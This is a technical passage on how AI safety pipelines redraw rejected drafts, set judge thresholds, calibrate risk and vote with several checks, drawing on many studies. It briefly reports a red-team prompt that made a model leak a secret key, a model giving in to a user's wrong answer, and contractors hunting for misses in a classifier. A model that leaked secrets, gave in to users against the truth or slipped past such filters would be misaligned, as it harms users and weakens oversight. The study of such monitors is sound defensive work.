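For any one prompt, F is the same at every draft, but across a mix of prompts, answers accepted on later drafts are much more likely to be unsafe, because the easy prompts already have an accepted answer. An answer that passes on the fourth draft is 26 times as likely to be unsafe as one that passes on the first.

The last column of the table gives a stopping rule. Suppose one unsafe release does as much harm as c safe releases do good, both compared with giving the user the fallback. Another draft is worth drawing if it offers more than c safe releases for each unsafe one. That ratio falls with every rejection, so once a draft is not worth drawing, no later draft is either, and the decision to continue depends only on the next draft's ratio. If c is 20, the third draft is worth drawing and the fourth is not, so the cap is three. After three rejections, the prompt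 is about as likely to be hard as ordinary.

The rule depends on an assumed share of hard prompts, which an operator may know only roughly. Errors in this share don't matter much, because a tenfold change is equivalent to about 1.3 rejections and moves the cap by one draft in the examples below.

| Share of prompts that are hard | Cap if c = 5 | Cap if c = 20 | Cap if c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 4 | 3 |
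| 1% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If c is above about 290 and 1% of prompts are hard, even the first draft is not worth generating. An operator in that position needs a better judge or a way to recognize hard prompts before drafting. A prompt filter could also set the cap on drafts. For example, if 10% of the prompts it flags are hard and 0.1% of the rest are, then at c = 20 the flagged prompts should get two drafts and the others four.

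An operator can roughly check the assumed mix of prompts by counting in the logs how many requests had five drafts rejected in a row. This would happen to about 59 requests in a million if every prompt were ordinary, and about 4,900 if 1% were hard. An operator with a cap below five can estimate the rate by continuing to draw and judge drafts for a small random sample of requests, without releasing the extra drafts.

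A long run of rejections can also mean that the judge is overcautious. Suppose another 1% of prompts are harmless questions about poisons or weapons in novels, for which 5% of drafts are unsafe but the judge rejects 90% of the safe ones. The judge then rejects 90% of all drafts for these prompts, slightly more than for the hard ones, so the number of rejections can't separate the two groups. Including these prompts lowers the chance that a prompt is hard after three rejections from 69% to 39%. The best cap at c = 20 is still three, because another draft is unlikely to help these users. But 74% of their requests end in the fallback, compared with 0.3% for ordinary prompts, and the only real remedy is to fix the judge.

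A stopping rule based on rejections in a row also ignores some of the evidence. When the judge rejects two drafts and accepts the third, the pipeline releases the third, although the two rejections still suggest a hard prompt. The pipeline could instead treat the drafts for one prompt as a lot, in the acceptance-sampling sense. It could draw three drafts, release the first accepted one if the judge rejects at most one of the three, and otherwise use the fallback. This plan produces an unsafe release for 1.7% of requests on the hard prompt and sends 5.5% of ordinary requests to the fallback, compared with 4.5% and 14% for a single draft. It uses an average of about 2.2 drafts per request if the pipeline stops as soon as the outcome is certain. A third of releases on the hard prompt are still unsafe, but the pipeline releases far fewer answers to it.

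All these figures assume that the judge's error rates are the same on both kinds of prompt. But Iyengar found that a language model judging software fixes was more lenient on easy problems than on difficult ones. Giving each problem its own error rates cut the average error in his forecasts from 5.4 percentage points to 2.7. An operator with separate estimates of α and β for hard prompts should use them in the odds calculation, since the miss rate on those prompts determines most of the damage from redrawing.

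### Tests on programming and mathematics

Most published measurements of draft caps come from programming, where researchers can check an answer by running it. When Stroebl and colleagues first posted their study as *Inference Scaling FLaws* (2024), some people hoped that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one if it kept trying until its program passed some tests. The study used the standard tests of HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks, as the judge, and a much larger hidden set of tests to determine which programs were correct. In this setup the judge never rejected a correct program, so its only errors were accepting incorrect ones.

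Their main conclusion is that even with unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy cannot exceed the share of its accepted programs that are correct, which is 1 − F in the notation used here. For several weaker models, this limit was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested, so no amount of computation would have closed the gap.

The researchers also looked for the best cap on the number of attempts. For each model, they generated 200 programs per task, shuffled the order 1,000 times, and scored each possible cap. A correct release earned one point, no release earned nothing, and a wrong release lost between zero and eight points. With a four-point penalty, the best cap was five or lower for all four models in that comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best cap was zero. The best cap was often below ten even though the scoring did not penalize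 computation.

The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is a fresh draw. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to the sharp split between easy and difficult tasks, the same selection effect as in the table of rejections. In their theoretical model, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 42% of tasks are difficult and 58% are easy. The generator is right 13% of the time on difficult tasks and 87% of the time on easy ones, and the tests reject 75% of wrong programs. A single rejection therefore raises the chance that the task is difficult from 42% to 83%. The best cap is three attempts if the penalty for a wrong release is 0.7 times the reward for a correct one, two if they are equal, and one if the penalty is twice the reward.

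Copying these caps into a safety layer would be a mistake. Difficult tasks made up nearly half of the paper's benchmark, but hard prompts may be a small fraction of a chatbot's traffic, which would allow more drafts. The harm from an unsafe answer may also be much larger relative to the benefit of a good one, which would reduce the number allowed. The paper also reports, without being able to explain it, that accepted programs became much less reliable with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but only gradually less reliable for the Code Llama and Command models. The best cap for those models was therefore considerably higher when errors did little harm. All of these models are far behind those of late 2026. The paper's method carries over better than its numbers. A developer can measure the share of hard prompts, decide how much harm an unsafe answer does relative to the benefit of a good one,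 and then calculate the cap.

Later work mostly supports the ceiling. Iyengar confirms that success levels off at the reliability of the accepted answers, and his formula shows why small experiments can be misleading. With few drafts, a pipeline has had few chances to release a bad answer, so it behaves almost as if its judge were perfect. In his tests on math and programming problems with a simulated judge, a standard curve fitted to 32 samples per problem kept predicting improvement, and its forecasts for up to 8,192 samples were off by an average of 7.6 percentage points. His formula, which includes the judge's error rates, was off by 1.9 points.

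Iyengar also tested a system that, after each rejection, revised its estimate of how likely each generator was to solve the problem. It then sent the next attempt to the generator that seemed most likely to produce a correct acceptance relative to its cost. In simulations based on measured success rates for programming contests, stopping at the first accepted program saved 5% to 25% of the budget with about the same success rate. Spending the savings on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. Revising the estimates helped mainly at small budgets, and the average benefit was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence about stopping rules for safety, since the system used rejections to find more successes and counted a wrong answer as no worse than no answer.

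When an operator upgrades the generator behind a safety layer, a miss rate measured on the old generator's drafts may be far too low for the new one's. Iyengar found that HumanEval's tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. With judges that give a score, Iyengar found that resetting the threshold for each generator removed this effect. Stroebl and colleagues found that a smaller share of a stronger model's accepted programs are wrong, which is consistent with Iyengar's result because the stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. If 90% of the weak model's programs and 10% of the strong model's were wrong, and the tests passed every correct one, F would be about 12% for the weak model and 3% for the strong one.

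When an operator uses a larger budget for a stricter threshold, the judge accepts fewer drafts and the pipeline draws more of them. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that accuracy at small budgets then generally reveals very little about accuracy at large ones, so a small trial may not give a useful forecast. A judge that will never get any better and one that will become perfect can produce the same early results, because accuracy at large budgets depends only on how well the judge separates the few drafts with the very highest scores. In the paper's experiments, a small model had up to 25 attempts at school mathematics problems. Two judges of different sizes did equally well when the average number of attempts was low, and a clear gap opened as it rose. Anyone who plans to change the threshold along with the cap should therefore measure α and β again at the new threshold.

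### What rejection sampling guarantees

A redrawing pipeline releases answers from the generator's own distribution, conditioned on acceptance. If the generator produces one acceptable answer twice as often as another, users receive it twice as often. The cap on drafts does not change these proportions and only adds some fallbacks.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, study exact checks, such as whether a text contains a certain phrase. The miss rate is then zero, so every released answer satisfies the constraint, however bad the generator is. They also show that of all the distributions that always satisfy the constraint, the generator's distribution conditioned on the constraint is the closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

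Training alone cannot give the same guarantee. Fine-tuning makes forbidden text less likely, but a language model's output layer never assigns any word a probability of exactly zero. Blocking a forbidden word at each step enforces the rule but distorts the probabilities of the remaining sentences. If "bad" often follows "not", for example, blocking "bad" makes every sentence that has reached "not" continue some other way, whereas rejection sampling discards the whole sentence and starts again. Kim and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP, a standard assumption in computer science, there are generators and checks for which no practical word-by-word language model can exactly reproduce the distribution of outputs that pass the check.

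Their own method, GUARD, first trains the generator to imitate the conditioned distribution and then applies rejection sampling to what it writes. The closer the imitation, the fewer drafts the pipeline needs. The formula is

D(g, a′) = D(g, g′) − log(acceptance rate)

where D is the divergence, g the ideal conditioned distribution, a′ the trained generator and g′ the distribution of what the pipeline releases. No divergence can be negative, so a small value on the left guarantees both a high acceptance rate and a result close to the ideal. A divergence of 0.7, for example, means that at least half the drafts pass, or two drafts at most on average. With an imperfect judge, a better generator helps even more. If training cut the unsafe rate on the hard prompt from 90% to 50%, the average number of drafts without a cap would fall from 7.4 to 2.1, and F from 33% to about 5%.

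A learned judge weakens the guarantee considerably. The released answers follow the generator's distribution conditioned on the judge's acceptance, which includes every kind of unsafe draft that the judge fails to recognize. Guarantees in the literature that sound stronger have the same limit. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes InferenceGuard, a method that checks an answer while the model is writing it. Each word may add to a running safety cost. The system tracks what remains of a fixed budget and treats any answer that uses it up as infinitely bad. The theorem states that if a policy exists whose expected cost under this rule is finite, the best policy stays within the budget "almost surely", which means with probability one.

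In the experiments, a learned model supplied the safety cost, and an answer counted as safe if its total cost stayed within a budget of 10. By that measure, InferenceGuard produced safe answers 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B, a small model without safety training, and 100% of the time with Beaver-7B-v3, which had safety training. The Alpaca figure is below 100% because the working version can search only a limited number of continuations. Both percentages measure how well the search satisfies the cost model, so a harmful answer that the model scored within the budget would count as safe, even in the 100% result. To learn how often the answers are really unsafe, an operator would still have to estimate the cost model's miss rate with human labels. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attempts to break the system to future work.

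Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid the problem by not using a judge that reads the text. Their algorithm uses several models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. It picks a model at random, draws a candidate answer, and looks up the probability that every model assigns to that answer. It accepts the answer with probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them, so an answer that only one model would have written almost never passes. If two models assign an answer a probability of 1% and a third assigns it 7%, then with s = 2 the algorithm accepts it a third of the time.

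The algorithm stops after R rounds and returns nothing if no candidate has passed. As in the simpler pipeline, the cap affects how often the algorithm returns an answer but not the mix of answers it returns. The algorithm guarantees that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average unsafe rate of the s safest models, so Kalai and colleagues explicitly treat the cap as a setting for risk tolerance. With ten rounds and an average unsafe rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 1%. The corresponding bound for a pipeline with a judge is N · bβ. It is nearly exact when acceptances are rare but loose on the hard prompt, where it gives 45% for ten drafts and the true figure is 25.5%.

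This guarantee holds for any definition of "unsafe", including kinds of harm that nobody thought to train a judge on. But it requires models that are safe on the given prompt and that assign similar probabilities to the same answers. Independently trained models may agree so little that the algorithm mostly returns nothing. And if 90% of each model's answers to a prompt are unsafe, the bound is already 90% after one round.

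## Where to set the acceptance threshold

A stricter threshold lowers the judge's miss rate β but raises its false rejection rate α. If the pipeline redraws after each rejection, a false rejection usually means only one more draft, so the operator can set a much stricter threshold than under filter-and-refuse.

### Strictness with and without redrawing

A standard model from signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much stricter. It assumes that the scores of safe and unsafe drafts follow two bell curves of equal width. For the judge in the worked example, their centers must be 2.9 standard deviations apart. Moving the threshold along the same curves gives the other rows of the table.

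| α | β | Ordinary requests left unanswered: one draft | Up to three drafts | Hard requests that get an unsafe answer: one draft | Up to three drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 4.6% | 0.01% | 25% | 51% |
| 10% | 5% | 14% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 11.8% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 33% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 52% | 14% | 0.15% | 0.4% |

Moving from one draft at α = 10% to up to three drafts at the stricter α = 30% cuts the share of ordinary requests left unanswered from 14% to 3.7%, and the share of hard requests that get an unsafe answer from 4.5% to 2.0%. The stricter pipeline generates an average of 1.4 drafts per ordinary request. Allowing three drafts while keeping α at 10% would have raised unsafe answers on hard requests to 11.8%, so the operator has to change the threshold and the draft limit together.

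This works only if safe drafts are common and the judge's false rejections are random. A 30% false rejection rate could also mean that the judge rejects every safe draft on 30% of topics. Redrawing would then not help, and 30% of harmless requests would end in the fallback whatever the cap on drafts. Real judges probably fall between these two cases. Real scores also rarely follow bell curves, especially in the tails, so an operator should measure the bottom rows of such a table rather than calculate them.

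### The value of another draft

Choosing a threshold requires a price for each outcome. Say that a safe answer is worth V, an unsafe one costs L, a draft costs c, and the fallback is worth zero. If the judge's score is the probability p that a draft is unsafe, releasing the draft is worth, on average,

u = (1 − p)V − pL

Let v* be the expected value of rejecting the draft and carrying on, after drafting costs. The pipeline should release the draft if u is at least v*. Drawing again costs c and then offers the better of the new draft's u and v*, so v* = E[max(u, v*)] − c, where E means the average over the generator's drafts. Rearranged, this is

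c = E[max(u − v*, 0)]

At the right threshold, the expected improvement from one more draft is just enough to justify generating it. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, take this rule from Weitzman's 1978 "Pandora's box" problem, in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and must decide when to stop.

For example, let V = 1, L = 500 and c = 0.02, and suppose the generator writes three kinds of draft.

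| Probability unsafe, p | Share of drafts | Value if released, u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 15% | −4.01 |
| 50% | 5% | −249.5 |

Only the cleanest kind of draft can be worth more than v*, so the equation becomes 0.02 = 0.8 × (0.9499 − v*), and v* is about 0.925. Since u = 1 − 501p, the pipeline should accept a draft only if p is at most 0.015%. If a rejection meant a refusal worth zero, the pipeline should accept any draft with a positive u, which means a p of up to 0.2%. Redrawing therefore makes the best threshold about 13 times as strict. Both thresholds sort these three kinds of draft identically, but they would give different results for a draft with a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. Releasing that draft is worth 0.50, so the pipeline should release it if the alternative is a refusal, but reject it if it can redraw.

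Without a cap, the threshold stays the same for every draft. With a cap of three drafts, it loosens from 0.022% on the first to 0.052% on the second and 0.2% on the last, when the only alternative is the fallback. These figures assume that each p already reflects the earlier rejections. If the judge scores each draft in isolation, the operator should raise p after every rejection, because the prompt is then more likely to be hard. A pipeline that releases the best of a batch needs a different rule, and its threshold may have to rise with N.

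The value of redrawing also depends on how often the generator writes a clean draft. If only 5% of drafts were clean, the threshold would loosen to 0.09%. If fewer than about 2% were clean, a clean draft would not be worth the expected number of redraws needed to find it, and the pipeline should go straight to the fallback.

An operator rarely knows these shares for a new prompt. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the stopping threshold while sampling and set it high at first so that the system doesn't stop too early. In their experiments, this took 15% to 35% fewer drafts than a fixed-size batch to reach the same quality. *BEACON* (2025) updates an estimate of the mean and spread of the scores after each draft, and also samples longer when the spread is uncertain. Both methods aim to maximize a quality score. Kalayci and colleagues also measure each draft against the 99th percentile of scores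 for its prompt, because scores vary so much between prompts. That would be a poor safety threshold, since even the top 1% of drafts for a hard prompt may be unsafe.

### Scores that misstate the risk

The stopping rule assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that one in a hundred of the drafts scored at 1% is unsafe. If the judge instead understates every risk tenfold, a redrawing pipeline that computes v* from the judge's scores still accepts the same drafts, because it compares each draft with the others that the generator produces, and their order hasn't changed. Filter-and-refuse does much worse, because the drafts with a true risk of 1% now score 0.1%, below its threshold of 0.2%, and releasing them cuts the average value of a request from 0.74 to 0.14.

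Errors that affect only some drafts are harder to deal with. If the judge gives one in a hundred of the 50% drafts the same score as a clean one, the chance that a released answer is unsafe rises from 0.01% to 0.04%, and v* should be 0.77 instead of 0.925. No threshold can remove those drafts without also removing the clean ones.

Checking such small probabilities takes many labels. In this example, the pipeline does more harm than refusing everyone if the true risk of its accepted drafts is above about 0.195%. Ruling that out with 95% confidence takes about 1,540 labeled accepted drafts, none of them unsafe. Confirming a risk of 0.01% or less with the same confidence takes about 30,000.

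### The Redwood injury filter

An operator can set the threshold without assigning a numerical value to harm. One way is to start from a limit on how often the system may refuse, as Cunningham and colleagues did at Anthropic. Another is to make the judge as strict as possible while keeping the answers good enough. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) took the second approach at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Their generator, a small language model trained on fan fiction, was given three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A draft was unsafe if it introduced a new injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or revealed that an existing injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death counted as injuries. The pipeline sampled up to 100 drafts, scored each with a classifier, and returned nothing if the classifier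 rejected them all.

To set the threshold, the researchers had contractors compare pairs of unfiltered drafts for the same prompt and choose the better one, with a tie counting as half a win for each. They could then use this one set of ratings to estimate how often a draft that passed any given threshold would beat an unfiltered one. A win rate of 50% meant no loss of quality, and a prompt left without an answer counted as a loss. The researchers chose the strictest threshold that kept the lower end of the win rate's 95% interval above 48%. This threshold was very strict, rejecting any draft with an injury score above about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a fresh comparison on 5,000 prompts, the filtered drafts won between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time, depending on the version of the classifier.

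The final version missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious drafts in a random test set of 100,033, a miss rate of 0.08% (95% interval about 0.01% to 0.3%). It also rejected about 25% of the safe text. During redrawing, the classifiers rejected 50% to 60% of the proposed drafts, presumably because the prompts with the most rejections also needed the most redraws. At that rate a request takes 2 to 2.5 drafts on average, compared with 1.3 if they had rejected a quarter of the drafts for every prompt. No draft passed for some prompts, including one in which creatures with sharp teeth had just turned on a group of soldiers.

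To estimate the released failure rate F, Ziegler and colleagues weighted each accepted test draft by one divided by its prompt's acceptance probability, which they estimated from 100 extra drafts per prompt. An accepted draft from a prompt with a 5% acceptance probability therefore counts twenty times. Weighting is necessary because the test set was built from single drafts, so prompts that mostly lead to rejections rarely appear among the accepted ones, whereas the real pipeline keeps drawing for those prompts until a draft passes. In the earlier mix of traffic with 1% hard prompts, dividing the misses by the number of accepted test drafts without weighting would give 0.34% instead of the true 0.62%.

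The weighted estimates for the four versions of the classifier ranged from 2.2 to 4.9 unsafe answers per 100,000. The weighting made little difference here, since the unweighted figures would have been about 2.7 to 4.2. But each estimate is based on two or three misses, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that the true rate could be substantially higher if the test set contained none of the rare misses that carry a large weight. There is also some doubt about the labels, because the researchers considered only one of the four distinct misses across all versions clearly injurious.

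The random test also failed to detect an improvement that mattered. The first and last versions each missed 2 of 2,447 drafts in that test, but contractors trying to find misses needed an average of 20 minutes per miss against the first version and 44 against the last. With a software tool, they needed 13 and 26 minutes.

Strictness did little harm here because a story can continue in many ways. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their system's reliability to this flexibility and leave open whether the result holds for other tasks. A question about a child's painkiller dose has few good answers, and a judge that wrongly rejects one of them will probably reject the rest.

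### Filtering one token at a time

Rejecting a whole draft over one bad phrase is wasteful. The filter in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* instead checks single tokens, each a word or part of a word. A small network reads the generator's internal state and estimates the value of the text so far, which is the probability that the finished answer will be safe. At each step the generator proposes K candidate tokens, and the filter accepts the first one that gives the text a value of at least the threshold t. If all K fail, it uses the one that gives the highest value, so the pipeline can still release text that fell below the threshold.

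The threshold t has a precise meaning if the values are exact. Let s be the chance that the unfiltered generator answers a prompt safely. The share of safe answers that the filter disturbs at any point is at most

t/(1 − t) × the average of (1 − s)/s

where the average is over prompts, weighted by how often they produce safe answers. The proof treats the odds that an answer is unsafe as a gambler's stake in a fair game. Among answers that turn out safe, those odds have no tendency to rise or fall, and a stake in a fair game grows k-fold with probability at most 1/k. On the ordinary prompt, the odds start at 1 to 19. With t = 50%, the filter steps in only if they pass 1 to 1, a 19-fold rise, so it disturbs at most 1/19 of safe answers, or 5.3%. On the hard prompt, the odds start at 9 to 1, and the bound is meaningless unless t is below 10%.

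This limits false rejections, but it does not similarly limit misses once the values are estimates. In experiments on three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84%, 76% and 86% to 93.5%, 93.5% and 92.5%. The settings allowed it to disturb up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe answers, respectively. A disturbed answer may differ from the original by only a few words, whereas refusal rates that high would be absurd. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so these figures would not reflect harm that it consistently overlooks.

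### Conformal risk control

Errors in the estimated values break the proof, so *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* sets t by conformal risk control, a method whose guarantee does not depend on the quality of the scores. The operator labels n examples and defines a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. To control misses, for example, the loss can be 1 if a draft is unsafe and passes, and 0 otherwise. The operator then picks the most lenient threshold for which

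(total loss on the n examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

With 1,000 labeled drafts and a target of 0.5%, this is the most lenient threshold that lets through at most four unsafe drafts. The extra 1 allows for the worst case on the next, unlabeled draft. The expected loss on that draft is then no more than the target, provided that the labeled drafts and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any of the 1,001 was equally likely to be the new one. The token filter uses the same method to limit the opposite error, disturbing safe answers. It records the lowest value that each of n safe answers reaches and sets t to limit the share that fall below it. If the value estimates are poor, the threshold will be lenient and catch little harm, but the limit on disturbed safe answers still holds.

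Very small targets require many labeled drafts. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that with n labeled drafts, a target below about 1/(n + 1) forces the filter to block everything, because the extra 1 alone contributes 1/(n + 1), which exceeds the target. A target of one in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 labeled drafts.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that the true rate after a single calibration can exceed the target without violating the guarantee. In the example with 1,000 drafts, about 44% of calibrations would give a true rate above 0.5%, and about 3% would give a rate above 1%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying below 0.5% needs a threshold that lets through at most one unsafe draft in the labeled calibration set, instead of four.

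It also matters whether the target rate is a share of all drafts or of released answers. On the hard prompt, 4.5% of drafts are both unsafe and accepted, so the worked-example judge would meet a target of 5% per draft even though a third of the released answers were unsafe. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, give the example of a hospital whose contract limits failures to 5% of released answers, which is a limit on F. But F can rise as the threshold gets stricter, if the change removes more safe drafts than unsafe ones, and the standard guarantee does not cover a loss that can rise in this way.

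Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves a version for F with an added margin of

2 × max(target, 1 − target) × E[K] / (n + 1)

where K is the largest number of places that the threshold would move in the ranking of examples if one example were left out. If K averages two, the margin for 1,000 examples is 0.4 percentage points, nearly as much as a target of 0.5%.

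Redrawing causes a similar problem even if the operator counts unsafe answers per request. A stricter threshold can increase the loss by rejecting a safe first draft and releasing an unsafe second one. A simple remedy is to draw all N drafts for each calibration prompt and count a loss if any of them is unsafe and passes. This loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and it is never smaller than the real loss. On the hard prompt, it is 12.9% for three drafts, close to the true 11.8%, but 37% for ten drafts, well above the true 25.5%.

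### When the traffic changes

Conformal guarantees apply to live traffic only if it resembles the labeled examples. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, assumes that calibration and deployment documents come from the same distribution. That assumption may not hold for a public chatbot. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which sets thresholds for the tool calls of AI agents, proves that after a shift the expected loss is at most the target plus the total variation distance between the old and new traffic. That distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two. If prompts of a new kind replace 1% of the traffic, a target of 0.5% gives a bound of 1.5%, and a target of 0.01% gives a bound of 1.01%, almost all of which comes from the shift.

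A threshold can meet an overall target while one group has a high loss rate, even without a distribution shift. A group that makes up 1% of traffic could have a loss rate of 50% and add only half a percentage point to the average. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* therefore calibrates a separate threshold for each group, which requires enough labels from each.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, tested a calibrated threshold under a shift. They built the test from a public set of questions about short passages, in which a system first has to find the right passage. They set a target of 8% for the rate of accepted failures, calibrated a threshold on the system's confidence in its final answer, and then made the right passage harder to find. The rate reached 31.7%, partly because of the shift and partly because the confidence score reflected little about whether the system had found the right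 passage. A threshold on a score for the whole run, including the search, kept the rate near zero, but the system intervened on 68% of runs instead of 45%.

The most direct repair is to label new traffic and calibrate again, which removes the extra term from the bound. A less expensive option is to reweight the old labels to match the new mix. If 10 of 1,000 labeled prompts are hard and live traffic becomes 20% hard, each hard example gets a weight of 20. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the weighted set then carries about as much information as 215 unweighted examples. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a guarantee for known weights but leaves estimated weights to future work, and operators nearly always have to estimate them. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of prompts that are missing from the old labeled set. Opoku and Banahene conclude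 that after a shift no method can certify the same risk without some assumption that connects the old traffic to the new.

Khosravi and Huo instead adjust the threshold during deployment. Their method tracks the evidence that each of 15 candidate thresholds is safe and uses the most lenient one with enough evidence. Under their assumptions about how fast the system changes, with high probability the failure rate among released answers stays close to the target at every moment. The method needs an automatic check of the outputs, such as one for arithmetic or legal citations. Few kinds of harm have such a check, and the guarantee covers only the failures it can detect.

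## Several checks on one draft

Moving a judge's threshold lowers one of its error rates only by raising the other, but checking the same draft several times can lower both. The pipeline runs n checks, releases the draft if at least k of them approve, and otherwise draws a new one. The checks can be repeated calls to one judge or single calls to several. They help more when they make mistakes on different drafts, but recent measurements suggest that language models often make mistakes on the same ones.

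### Voting rules

If the checks err independently, the number of approvals follows a binomial distribution. The chances that a safe and an unsafe draft pass are

P_safe = Σ C(n, i) · (1 − α)^i · α^(n−i)

P_unsafe = Σ C(n, i) · β^i · (1 − β)^(n−i)

where both sums run from i = k to n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i checks out of n. The released failure rate is then

F = b · P_unsafe / [b · P_unsafe + (1 − b) · P_safe]

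If two of three checks must approve a draft, for example, an unsafe draft passes when exactly two checks miss it (3 × 0.05² × 0.95) or all three do (0.05³), a total probability of 0.73%. The table shows the results of several rules for the judge in the worked example.

| Approvals required | Safe drafts rejected | Unsafe drafts accepted | F, ordinary prompt | F, hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
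| 1 of 1 | 10% | 5% | 0.29% | 33% |
| 2 of 2 | 19% | 0.25% | 0.016% | 2.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.73% | 0.039% | 6.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 27% | 0.013% | 0.0009% | 0.15% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.12% | 0.006% | 1.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.003% | 0.0002% | 0.03% |

Requiring two approvals out of three rejects fewer safe drafts and lets through fewer unsafe ones than a single check does. Requiring four out of five rejects slightly fewer safe drafts than a single check and lets through about 1/1,700 as many unsafe ones. Requiring unanimous approval is the strictest rule for any given number of checks, but it rejects more safe drafts with every check added.

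Factories repeat inspections for the same reason. In 1987 Jaraiedi, Kochhar and Jaisingh modeled products that go through several rounds of 100% inspection, where both kinds of error can occur in each round. Their model gives the average outgoing quality and the smallest number of inspections that meets a quality goal. If a draft has to pass every check by the judge in the worked example, each check multiplies the odds that an accepted draft is safe by 18. Getting F down to 1% on the hard prompt requires multiplying those odds by 891. Two checks multiply them by 324 and three by 5,832, so three checks are needed. Those three checks also reject 27% of safe drafts, which would be expensive for a factory that scraps what it rejects, but a pipeline can usually draw another draft.

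In a 1998 paper, Jaraiedi, Segall and Rajamohan also let inspectors record whether they are sure of a decision. A pipeline could similarly mark each verdict as sure or unsure and run extra checks only on drafts with unsure verdicts.

A system that runs several checks on a draft can stop the vote as soon as the outcome is certain. Under the four-of-five rule, two rejections or four approvals settle the vote, so an unsafe draft needs an average of only 2.1 checks and a safe one needs 4.3. The decision is always the same as if all five checks had run, but it takes longer because the checks have to run one after another instead of at the same time.

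### The Watts and Sokol experiments

The most direct test of voting with redrawing is Watts and Sokol's 2026 paper, *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, which used identical copies of a language model as checkers. The copies could disagree because each one sampled its answer at random. If too few approved a draft, the generator wrote a new one, with no limit on the number of drafts.

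One task tested whether a model gives in to a user who is wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, almost always gave the correct answer, 7, to an algebra problem. A scripted user then insisted that the answer was 5, and 62 of the model's 100 second answers were wrong. The checkers saw only the problem and the final answer. In the other task, GPT-3.5-turbo played a customer service agent with a secret employee key. A hostile prompt got it to reveal something about the key in 11 of 50 attempts. For this task, the checkers read the prompt and the reply and reasoned about them before giving a verdict.

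Watts and Sokol ran 50 checks on each of these sample drafts to measure the error rates. In the algebra task, "unsafe" means wrong.

| | Algebra | Secret key |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate, b | 62% | 22% |
| False rejection rate of one check, α | 27.1% | 4.7% |
| Miss rate of one check, β | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| Cost of one check, as a multiple of one draft | 0.29 | 1.41 |

They predict the failure rate in two ways. The average-based estimator puts the numbers in this table into the binomial formulas. It treats all unsafe drafts as equally likely to fool a check, which makes it too optimistic, because the drafts that fool checks most often make up a larger share of what gets released. The draft-by-draft estimator avoids this by keeping a separate approval rate for each sample draft. It calculates each one's chance of passing the vote, adds up those chances for the unsafe drafts, and divides by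 the total for all drafts. In both cases the average cost of an answer, in multiples of the cost of one draft, is

(1 + n × cost of one check) / share of drafts accepted

To test the predictions, Watts and Sokol ran each pipeline with six checks per draft until it had released 1,000 answers.

| | Algebra | Secret key |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts generated | 2,405 | 1,137 |
| Observed failure rate | 15.6% | 3.2% |
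| 95% interval | 13.4–17.8% | 2.3–4.5% |
| Average-based prediction | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Draft-by-draft prediction | 17.2% | 4.2% |

The compute predictions for the algebra task were also close, at 6.42 and 6.48 times the compute of a single unchecked draft, compared with an observed 6.61.

The paper gives the rule as n = 6 and k = 4, with k defined as the number of approvals required, but its predictions match a rule requiring three. With three approvals, the average-based formula gives failure rates of 15.5% and 2.2%, exactly the printed figures. With four, it gives 3.7% and 0.35%. The number of drafts also fits three, since 42% of algebra drafts passed and the formula predicts 43% with three approvals and 31% with four. The likely explanation is that an earlier version of the paper, Watts and Sokol (2024), defined k as the number of disapprovals that triggers a redraw. Under that definition,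 four disapprovals out of six trigger a redraw, so a draft needs three approvals to pass. The 2026 text changed the definition but apparently not the program. Anyone who copies the printed rule will get a stricter filter than the one in the experiment and will need more drafts on average.

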